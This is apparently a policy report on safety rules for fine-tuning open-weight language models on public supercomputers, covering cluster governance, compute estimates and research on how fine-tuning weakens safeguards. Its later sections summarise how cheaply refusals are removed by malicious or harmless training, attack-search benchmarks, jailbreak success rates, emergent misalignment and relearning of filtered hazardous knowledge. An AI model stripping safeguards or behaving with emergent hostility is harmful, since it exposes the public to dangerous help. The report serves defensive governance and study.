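# Safety rules for fine-tuning open-weight AI models on public research computers

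## Public research clusters, open-weight models and fine-tuning

Public research compute is computing time that a state or university pays for and grants to researchers, usually free of charge. Most of it comes from clusters, which are large shared computers made of thousands of processors working together. Scientists have used clusters for decades to model the weather, the climate and nuclear weapons. Many now use them to fine-tune, or retrain, language models that companies have put online for anyone to download. Fine-tuning lets a small university group teach a model a new language or speciality for a fraction of the cost of training the original. It can also make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, a safety concern that the people who run clusters did not have with weather simulations.

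### Who owns, runs and uses the clusters

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) defines public compute broadly, as any initiative that uses government funds to give particular groups access to computing. It identifies four types. The US Department of Energy and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that buys and shares supercomputers, provide general-purpose machines. Britain's AI Research Resource and the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) provide computing specifically for AI. China links networks of city-owned data centres, and India gives out vouchers for commercial clouds. Voucher users are bound by the cloud company's terms, but the host of a public machine (the university, laboratory or centre that runs the cluster and contracts with its users) can write its own.

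The owner, funders and host of a public supercomputer are often different bodies. EuroHPC owns JUPITER, Europe's most powerful computer, and paid half its cost, according to EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025). Two German ministries, one federal and one regional, split the rest. The Jülich research centre hosts the machine, and EuroHPC and a German body, the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, both allocate time on it. Any of these institutions could write a rule about fine-tuning, and each could reasonably assume that another had already done so.

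Other countries have simpler arrangements. Britain's science ministry funds Isambard-AI, and the University of Bristol runs it. Academics and companies apply through competitive calls, and start-ups can also get access through a government investment fund, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. ETH Zurich's national supercomputing centre, CSCS, runs Alps in Lugano. AIST, a Japanese national laboratory, runs ABCI 3.0 with money from the economy ministry, according to the OECD's *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)* (2026). ABCI is an exception to free access because its users buy points to spend on computing time.

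The NAIRR pilot is a programme that gives researchers access to many machines. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a dozen federally funded systems, along with cloud credits and model access from companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Only five of the systems have processors of the same generation as the European and Japanese machines. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) estimate that the whole pilot has computing power equivalent to roughly 5,000 NVIDIA H100s, which they think is too little for the country's researchers.

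| Cluster | Processors | Most GPU-hours in a year | Source for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 GH200 | 210 million | EuroHPC JU |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 Grace Hopper | 94 million | ETH Zurich's *'Alps' supercomputer inaugurated* (2024) |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,128 H200 | 54 million | OECD |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 GH200 | 48 million | University of Bristol |
| NAIRR pilot, five newest-generation systems | 1,360 H100 or GH200 | 12 million | Dahan and colleagues |

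A GPU is the kind of processor that does most AI work, and a GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. The GH200, or Grace Hopper, combines an H100-generation GPU with an ordinary processor. The yearly figures are the number of GPUs times 8,760 hours, so they include time when GPUs are idle or under repair.

Isambard-AI had close to 4,000 users in its first year, and every call for access drew more requests than the machine could meet, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. Users' projects include cameras that spot sick dairy cows, models of early Alzheimer's disease and a language model for Welsh and Cornish. The UK AI Security Institute used the machine to show that a few hundred corrupted documents are enough to compromise a model. The grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description* list AI safety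 research among the machine's purposes. Any rule for such a cluster has to allow researchers to study dangerous behaviour deliberately.

### What "sub-frontier" means

A sub-frontier cluster can adapt large models or train medium-sized ones, but it is too small to train the most capable models of its day. EU law provides a rough yardstick. In January 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) amended the rules of EuroHPC so that it could support "AI gigafactories", sites big enough for very large models. The existing EU programme of AI factories surrounds public supercomputers, including JUPITER, with data and support services. Even the most advanced AI factories will be "capable of developing mainly middle-range AI models" (recital 4). The Council expects the next generation of frontier models to need at least three to four times as many top processors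 as the most powerful AI factories now have (recital 6).

An EU slide deck, *High-Performance Computing* (2026), lists around 25,000 advanced processors in each of the largest AI factories and more than 100,000 in a gigafactory. By that measure, every machine in the table is sub-frontier, most by a wide margin.

Mid-sized models are still substantial projects. Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) used ABCI 3.0 to train its LLM-jp-4 models from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training France's 7-billion-parameter Lucie model took 574,564 GPU-hours on the public machine Jean Zay. That was roughly 5% of what the machine's H100s can deliver in a year, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

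### Open weights and safety training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) notes that "open source" in AI mostly means only this, and that the training data often stay private. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, letting developers anywhere download, run and adapt it for research or products, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Once thousands of people have copied a model, the original developer cannot recall it or see what they do with it.

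Developers usually build a model in two stages. Pretraining on trillions of tokens gives it knowledge and fluency. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, and normally includes safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends. Some developers publish the model from each stage, while others publish only the finished one. Swallow LLM's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) notes that OpenAI released no purely pretrained version of its GPT-OSS models, so the Japanese team that adapted them had to start from the post-trained ones.

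A host can easily overlook whether a project's base model, the open-weight model it starts with, has had safety training, so this is worth asking about. Fine-tuning may damage the safeguards that safety training produced. If the base model had no such training, the final model will have only the safeguards the project adds.

### The forms of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In full fine-tuning, every parameter can change, which takes a lot of memory. Sjöberg's *Developing an LLM using Finish with LUMI* gives the example of a model with 140 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the weights alone take up about 280 gigabytes and need at least five of the 64-gigabyte processors in the Finnish supercomputer LUMI. Training also has to store a gradient for each parameter (the direction in which to adjust it) and the running averages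 used by the optimiser, the program that makes the adjustments. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter in total, eight times as much as the weights alone.

Adapter tuning avoids most of that burden. In its best-known form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the user freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The tuned model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and the narrow dimension they share is called the rank. For a square matrix with 5,000 rows and a rank of 32, the correction has 320,000 numbers against 25 million in the original, a little over 1%. The adapter is a small file that anyone with the base model can attach or remove. The method is still used on strong models. Raschka (2026), in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, describes a rank-32 adapter that turns a 27-billion-parameter Qwen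 model into a coding agent and credits it with very strong benchmark results.

Continued pretraining is among the most compute-intensive methods. The team resumes the model's original training, in which it learns to predict text, on billions of new tokens, most often to add a language. The team then usually repeats some post-training, either on worked examples or by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training favours those that score well. Each of these methods produces a tuned model, and a single project may use all of them in turn.

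### Counting the compute

Two formulas let a host turn a project plan into an amount of computing. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The first formula starts from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating the corrections on the way back takes about four more operations. With an adapter, the frozen weights need no corrections of their own, so the factor drops towards four. The formula specifies "active" parameters because most of the largest models are now mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each token.

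The second formula starts from the machine:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Here 3,600 converts hours to seconds, peak speed is the manufacturer's figure in FLOP per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the job achieves.

The two formulas should give roughly the same result. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, for which the first formula gives 1.02 × 10²¹ FLOP. The run took 790 GPU-hours at about 382 trillion FLOP per second on each GH200, a utilisation of about 39%. The second formula gives 1.09 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 7% more. A host can compare an application with the cluster's logs in the same way.

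Utilisation is the weak point, because it varies and is not always defined the same way. It averaged around 21% over the training of another model, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). For the post-training stages, the developers report 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 4,000 GPU-hours, or about 8% of peak if they used the same A100 processors as for pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives 57% for a speed of 449 trillion FLOP per second on GH200s, measured against an "achievable" peak. Against the manufacturer's figure of about 989 trillion, it would be 45%.

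Larger errors come from entering the wrong number in the formulas, such as total parameters instead of active ones. An Indian company, Gnani.AI, adapted an NVIDIA model and enlarged its vocabulary, which brought it to 31.75 billion parameters, of which 3.31 billion are active. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports about 25,147 H200 GPU-hours for a training phase of 974 billion tokens. The formulas give a believable utilisation of 22% with active parameters, but with total parameters they imply that each GPU ran at twice its maximum speed.

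Advertised speeds are misleading in a similar way. Bristol advertises over 21 exaFLOP per second of "AI performance" for Isambard-AI (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP), while ABCI's figure is 6.2, although ABCI has more processors with the same peak speed. ABCI's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training. Isambard-AI's can only be right for 8-bit arithmetic with a shortcut that skips zeros, which is the basis EuroHPC openly states for JUPITER's figure. A host that used a figure like Isambard-AI's in the second formula would overstate the compute of a typical training run about fourfold.

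The term "sub-frontier" reflects how hosts share these machines as much as what the hardware can do. By the same arithmetic, all of JUPITER, running at the speed given in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days. That would be a very large training run, but the host would have to turn away every other user for those ninety days.

### What adaptation projects look like in practice

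In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) used the LUMI supercomputer to improve the Estonian of two 8-billion-parameter models: Meta's Llama 3.1 and Apertus, which was developed in the Swiss public research system. They started with the versions that had no instruction training. Llama was then trained on 47.9 billion tokens of Estonian, English, computer code, mathematics and instructions, a mixture meant to keep it from losing existing abilities. Its average score on Estonian tests rose from 54.0 to 69.5, while its English average fell from 76.9 to 75.4.

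The team trained the model on 766,000 example exchanges and on human preferences to restore its behaviour as an assistant. They also added a "chat vector", the parameter-by-parameter difference between Meta's instruction-trained Llama and the base version. They evaluated the model's Estonian, its ability to follow instructions, and what it had lost in English and other fields. Refusal of harmful requests was not a main focus of the evaluation.

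The Llama run took 10,592 GPU-hours and the Apertus run 15,744, on a machine that counts each half of a double processor as one GPU. That is about a fiftieth of what Lucie needed to train from scratch, and on slower hardware. All the experiments together took about 100,000 GPU-hours. The two main runs made up only a quarter of that, so a host that reviewed only those runs would have missed most of the training.

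Finland's Poro 2 was a bigger job of the same kind. According to AMD Silo AI's *Poro 2 70B Base Model Card*, the company and the University of Turku's language group continued pretraining Llama 3.1 70B on 165 billion tokens, also on LUMI. The first formula gives 6.9 × 10²² FLOP. At the speed the Estonian team achieved, that would take roughly 320,000 GPU-hours on LUMI, or about sixteen hours of the entire machine.

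In Japan, the Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST used ABCI 3.0 and a university machine, TSUBAME 4.0, to adapt the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Swallow LLM reports continued pretraining on 400 billion tokens, followed by training on examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The larger model gained 11.4 points on a test of knowledge about Japan and lost 8.6 on a hard science test in English, for reasons the team had not yet worked out. GPT-OSS 120B has only about 5 billion active parameters, so the pretraining phase comes to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. At 20% utilisation, that is about 17,000 GPU-hours on H200s. This is far less computing than Poro 2 needed, even though the model has more parameters and was trained on more than twice as much text.

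ABCI's *日本語版医療特化型ＬＬＭの社会実装に向けた安全性検証・実証*, a summary of a project on medical language models, lists a further derivative, Medical-GPT-OSS-Swallow-120B, among the results. One project's tuned model can become the next project's base model, and each step takes the model further from the company that did the original safety training.

Tuning can change a model in ways nobody intended, as it did at Gnani.AI, a company that, as far as is known, did not use a public cluster for the work. Raj and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the model's mathematics, science and instruction-following, and all three got better. But the scoring did not require answers to be in the language of the question, and on one set of reading tests in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

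### The strongest open models and the hardware to tune them

Chinese companies make the top five models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* in late 2026. The table compares the models' sizes with the memory of Isambard-AI, which has about 864 gigabytes per node (a unit of four processors). The node counts are based on 2 bytes per parameter to hold the weights and 16 for full fine-tuning.

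| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Nodes to hold the weights | Nodes for full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 7 | 52 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 50.2 billion | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 2 | 14 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 560 billion | 25 billion | 2 | 11 |

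These are minimums. They exclude the working memory needed for the text being processed during training, and they count slower CPU memory as well as GPU memory. A team that kept everything in GPU memory would need more than twice as many nodes. The software is also difficult to set up. Sjöberg mentions that even the original Poro, a far smaller model than any of these, needed a heavily modified training program.

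Even so, 52 nodes are under 4% of Isambard-AI. Training Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same 48 billion tokens that the Estonians used for Llama would take 3 × 10²² FLOP by the first formula, less than half of Poro 2's total. At 20% utilisation, that would take around 42,000 GPU-hours, or a little over eight days on those 52 nodes. It would cost about $73,000 at the $1.75 per GPU-hour that *Alignment Pretraining* assumes. Training an adapter would need far less memory, most of it for the weights, which fit on 7 nodes. A cluster much too small to build the strongest open-weight model can therefore retrain it within an ordinary research allocation, the computing time a host grants to one project.

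## What fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards

A research group that retrains a strong open-weight model can make it less safe in four ways. It can deliberately train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. It can weaken those refusals by accident while training on harmless data. Training on a narrow set of bad examples can make the model behave badly in areas the examples didn't cover, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Finally, training can add hazardous knowledge or skills that the model lacked. There is strong evidence that refusals are easy to remove. There is less evidence on how much danger this adds, and the amount depends heavily on the model.

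### Why safety training is shallow

Safety training changes a model's responses much more than its knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) collects evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. If the pretraining text included a lot of virology, the model retains that knowledge after safety training, which only makes it likely to decline certain questions.

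Researchers have located part of this behaviour inside models. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that refusals depend on a specific structure in the weights and that a model without it reliably answers harmful requests. The newer paper proposes repairing a tuned model whose refusals have weakened by copying the structure from the base model. Removing or restoring the structure changes the refusals and leaves most of the knowledge alone, which would be much harder if the two were thoroughly mixed together.

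A company that runs a model on its own computers can also watch for abuse, cut off users and update the safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that none of this works on downloaded weights. The US standards agency NIST (2026) found GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, potentially harder to manipulate with cleverly worded prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. But the agency added that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

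Besides refusals, fine-tuning can remove the hidden mark that some developers build in to identify text as AI-generated, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

### Deliberate removal of refusals

Toh and Jain summarise the basic findings, which date from 2023. Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, or even on harmless data, weakened a model's safety training. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, using a LoRA adapter and less than $200 of computing. Another team removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service, although the developer could detect the attempt and withdraw access.

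For some years afterwards, models and defences were hard to compare because each research team used its own attacks and measure of harm. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened. Some of the tampering was harmless training that any project might do, but most was deliberate. For each model, a program searched for the most damaging way to run each attack, as a determined attacker would.

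A second AI model then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing. The team also required each tampered model to keep at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that requirement, the search could have selected a model that agreed to every request but had lost the ability to give useful answers.

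For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced a harm score above 0.74 with little loss of ability. The worst scores for the ordinary 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were between 0.86 and 0.90. Harmful training with an adapter is a smaller job than harmful training of the whole model, but it damaged refusals almost as much, with an average harm score of 0.81 compared with 0.82.

Starting the attack from a pretrained rather than a post-trained model made little consistent difference. After malicious training, the post-trained version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and the pretrained version 0.84, which suggests that post-training gave some protection. In the Llama family, the post-trained models scored higher, apparently because they wrote better answers to harmful requests once they had stopped refusing. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a popular model, had weak safeguards to begin with and scored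 0.64 before any tampering.

The hardened models were the most disappointing part of the results. The table compares the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct with two of them.

| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | Worst harm score after tampering | MMLU-Pro score before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | about 0.45 |
| Hardened with CRL | 0.87 | about 0.45 |
| Hardened with TAR | 0.76 | about 0.18 |

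CRL trains the model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests apart, while TAR trains it against simulated attacks. TAR gave some protection, but the model lost much of its general ability. About 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from incorrect answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models. Two of the defences nearly destroyed the general ability of the Llama models and still left average harm scores of at least 0.70. Four others changed the average harm score by no more than 0.04 on two of the three models. The team then adjusted two defences to resist a much weaker attack, and these did better against it. One cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama 3 8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, the scores stayed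 at 0.82 or higher. Existing defences may help against careless or half-hearted changes, but a host should not expect them to stop someone who is trying to remove a model's safeguards.

Claims of tamper resistance by a defence's own inventors deserve particular caution. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of the review of open problems cited above, papers introducing a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. In tests by outside teams, the best defence has survived several hundred steps.

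TamperBench's main weakness is that it mostly tests small models. It includes a few attacks on larger ones, which showed no sign that size helps a model resist tampering. Under the same kind of attack, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a smaller version. But the strongest open-weight models are now far larger than these, and evidence about them is patchier.

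The best-documented case is GLM-5.3, a 753-billion-parameter model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that attackers using simple techniques could get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, and their figure does not measure the effect of fine-tuning alone. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about Anthropic's analysis, says removing the safeguards costs about $1,200. That figure is second-hand but plausible, since GLM-5.3 is more than ten times the size of the model that Lermen and colleagues tampered with for under $200.

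At the $1.75 per GPU-hour used earlier, $1,200 would buy about 690 GPU-hours, which all of Isambard-AI's GPUs together provide in under eight minutes.

Tse and colleagues are less worried about the largest models. They argue that serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing and expertise, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Z.ai co-wrote this framework, so it has an interest in the answer. The argument still has some force, because a job with a low total bill may still need expensive equipment. GLM-5.3 needs two Isambard-AI nodes just to hold its weights. Few individuals have such hardware at home, but a public cluster provides it, which bears on whether the cluster should have duties of its own.

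The difficulty of malicious fine-tuning also protects less than it seems to, because only one person has to succeed. Tse and colleagues note that a maliciously tuned model can spread to many users once it exists. Many such models are already in circulation. CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US military academy, ran a pilot test of how AI models respond to terrorist misuse. It found almost no guardrails on open-weight models whose refusals had already been removed.

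### Accidental weakening by harmless data

Few users of a public cluster will want to remove a model's refusals, but many more will weaken them without noticing. In TamperBench, harmless training raised harm scores with minimal loss of ability, though much less than malicious training did. The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct had an average harm score of 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after malicious training. The 0.35 is on the high side for a typical project, because the program searched for the most damaging settings in harmless training too. CRL did help against harmless training, lowering the average to 0.26.

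A likely reason is that ordinary training examples nearly always show a question followed by a helpful answer. Nothing in them rewards a refusal, so the training can push the model towards answering everything. Some harmless data do far more damage than others. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that take sound as input, using four harmless datasets. The share of harmful requests that the models answered rose from below 10% to as much as 87%. The 87% figure came from recordings that the researchers had specially selected from the harmless data, so it represents a possible worst case rather than a typical accident.

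In language projects, a model may also refuse properly in one language but not in another. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), which studied harmless fine-tuning in several languages, recommends repeating the safety tests in every language the model will serve, including any absent from the training data. It also suggests mixing a few dozen of the base model's own refusals into the data, then checking that the tuned model has not started to refuse harmless requests. The study's 45 main training runs took about 44 hours in total on one Apple laptop, so neither changing a model's safeguards nor researching how to prevent such changes requires a supercomputer.

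*Lost in Refusal* concludes that the usual safety measurements are not very reliable. Researchers typically have another model, known as a guard or judge, label each answer as safe or unsafe. Fine-tuning changes the style of the answers, which may affect the judge's labels. The paper therefore advises also giving the judge answers to harmless prompts. If the judge marks more of those as unsafe after fine-tuning, its labelling has changed, and the model may not have become more dangerous.

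Two reasonable measures of safety can give opposite results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used one judge to decide whether answers were harmful and another to decide whether the model had complied with the request. The models generally complied more often than they gave harmful answers, because a model can answer a worrying question with safe information. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama, compliance rose during training on harmless data while harmfulness fell, so a team could honestly report that the model had become safer or less safe, depending on which measure it used.

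TamperBench combines compliance with answer quality, so its scores are more informative than a count of refusals, but they still depend on the judge. Under malicious training, the same undefended Llama model averaged 0.85 with the main judge and 0.76 with an alternative. The ranking of models within each family held with both judges, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single score.

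### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment in 2025. They trained models to write code with security flaws, and some then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Later researchers found the same pattern with other kinds of data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as misbehavior in unrelated contexts that results from fine-tuning on harmful examples from one domain. A legitimate project could easily use data like this. A group that studies software vulnerabilities or bad medical advice, for example, needs bad examples.

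Emergent misalignment is real, but less common than the early reports might suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), by Schreiber and Goldstein, found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and severity generally rose with size (a correlation of 0.67). Twelve models is a small sample, but if the trend holds, the Estonian and Finnish projects, which used models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, had little reason to worry, while a group that tunes one of the strongest current models has more reason to check for the problem.

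Schreiber and Goldstein also found that stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance, because their models learned the intended task before they became misaligned. They recommend testing the model at intermediate points during training as well as at the end.

Other results suggest that early stopping may not be a complete cure. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews the follow-up studies and notes that, in Schreiber and Goldstein's own appendix, early stopping removed the effect in one model but only suppressed it in another. It also cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three remedies used in production. All three reduced the bad behaviour, but some of it remained and appeared only in particular contexts, including after harmless prompts. A team that tested its tuned model with a standard list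 of questions could miss the remaining behaviour.

Choosing a better-behaved base model may not prevent emergent misalignment either. The same review describes an experiment by Tice and colleagues, who compared models pretrained on four different mixtures of data. Emergent misalignment appeared in all four after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had behaved best beforehand.

The leading explanation for why training on one topic affects all the others is similar to the one for refusals. Fine-tuning seems to bring out something the model already contains. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage was broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. They used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would answer badly. *Do Emergent Misalignment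 Models Share a Circuit?* compared separately tuned models and looked for the attention heads (components that relate different parts of a text) most involved in the bad behaviour. Three of the top five were in the same place in every model. These findings are still a long way from a practical test, but they suggest that a team might one day be able to estimate the risk before using its computing allocation.

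### Adding hazardous knowledge or skill

A model that has stopped refusing is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to give useful answers. When TamperBench dropped its requirement to preserve general ability, full fine-tuning for maximum harm reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The model scored as very harmful on the usual measure, but it would have been little help with any task, criminal or otherwise.

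The danger of removing a model's refusals depends on what the model can do without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measured this for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of various sizes. Removing the safeguards exposed much more dangerous capability in the larger models than in the smaller ones. It sometimes made the answers worse, but not by enough to change that pattern. Most of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from models that are too small to be very dangerous, so its findings about refusals apply to large models better than any finding that little harm results.

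Fine-tuning can also add ability, as the Estonian project showed, and the method is not limited to languages. OpenAI ran the most direct test with hazardous subjects. Before publishing its gpt-oss models, it tuned them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The later section on evaluation covers this kind of worst-case testing.

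The results were fairly reassuring. The tuned models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time that was below the company's "High" level of risk in both fields. They may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, but it also had better training tools than almost any university group, so a typical cluster user would have struggled to get more out of the same model.

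The result does not carry over to the open models of late 2026, which start out much more capable. In one of Anthropic's tests, described by Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in a web browser component in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, did so in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while the previous GLM model completed none. Fasano and colleagues note that the US government's AI testing centre independently judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

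A model like this already had the hazardous skill when the developer published the weights, so fine-tuning only has to remove whatever restraint remains, which is easier than adding the skill. Something similar may be true in biology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. An equally capable open-weight model would depend on safeguards that a user can train away.

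### Filtering hazardous text out of pretraining

If refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the underlying knowledge, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it by removing material on, say, dangerous pathogens from the pretraining text. Anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge must then find suitable text and teach it from scratch, which takes much longer than removing refusals.

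The main evidence is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on filtered text. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), they found filtering ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the protection lasted for up to 10,000 training steps, or 305 million tokens.

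That is a big improvement over a few hundred steps, but it still takes little computing. By the first formula in the previous section, training 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 20% utilisation, this would take an H100 around 18 hours and cost roughly $30. The larger obstacle is collecting hundreds of millions of tokens of the right text. A determined group might manage it. A group with no harmful intent might already have the text, since 305 million tokens is less than 1% of what the Estonian team used for Llama. An ordinary web collection is unlikely to contain that much text on dangerous pathogens, but a large biomedical collection conceivably could, and a medical project that trained on it would unintentionally restore what the original developer had removed.

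Newer methods may make it harder to restore removed knowledge through fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the text and also trained the model during pretraining to be bad at predicting the unwanted material, using ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Making a model "unlearn" the same knowledge after pretraining worked much less well, because fine-tuning could rapidly bring it back. The trade-off between protection and lost ability improved with model size in their experiments, but it is not yet known whether the advantage holds for models hundreds of times larger.

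Researchers are also trying filtering on models of biological sequences, which some cluster users will find more useful than chatbots. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at viral proteins without reducing their performance elsewhere. The developers of Evo2-7B, a model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes a test of whether fine-tuning on such viruses restores the missing ability. The data used for such fine-tuning could be public sequences that virologists have good reason to use.

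A filter that works on whole documents can discard useful text, because it will throw out an otherwise harmless document over a few hazardous sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* explores removing individual tokens instead. A harder question is whether a model can be excellent at biology or programming in general while remaining poor at the dangerous parts. Thinking Machines Lab, which had just released two open-weight models, lists this among its research aims in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

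Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information at run time, as Tse and colleagues warn, though they count filtering among the most durable defences available. A user can paste a scientific paper into the prompt or connect the model to a search engine. A capable model can reason about material it has never encountered, and most new models are designed to use search tools. OpenAI, for example, gave gpt-oss web browsing when it tuned the model for biology.

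Only the developer who pretrains a model can filter its pretraining data. A research group that fine-tunes an existing model can choose one pretrained on filtered data, if a suitable one exists.

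## Whether a public cluster should carry safety duties of its own

Anyone determined to remove a model's safeguards can do it cheaply without a public supercomputer, so it is reasonable to ask why a host should have any safety duties beyond obeying the law. Such duties might include asking applicants about risks, testing tuned models or limiting their release. All of these take time and may have little effect on the people most likely to cause harm.

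### The case for duties

The argument for safety duties has four premises: the state pays for the work, the host can see it and refuse it, some fine-tuned models could help someone cause serious harm, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.

An early argument for giving public clusters safety duties came from Heim and Anderljung (2022), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit based in Oxford. Their *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* asked the task force planning the NAIRR to keep models trained with public money from being misused by criminals, propagandists or autocratic governments. Public funding alone is a weak reason for this, since states also pay for roads and highway agencies aren't expected to ask drivers where they are going. But a cluster can take far fewer users than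 a road, so its host has to choose between projects. Heim and Anderljung argued that the choice should depend on how well applicants foresee and prevent risks, as well as on scientific merit. A host that turned down good projects to make room for a dangerous one would bear some responsibility for the result.

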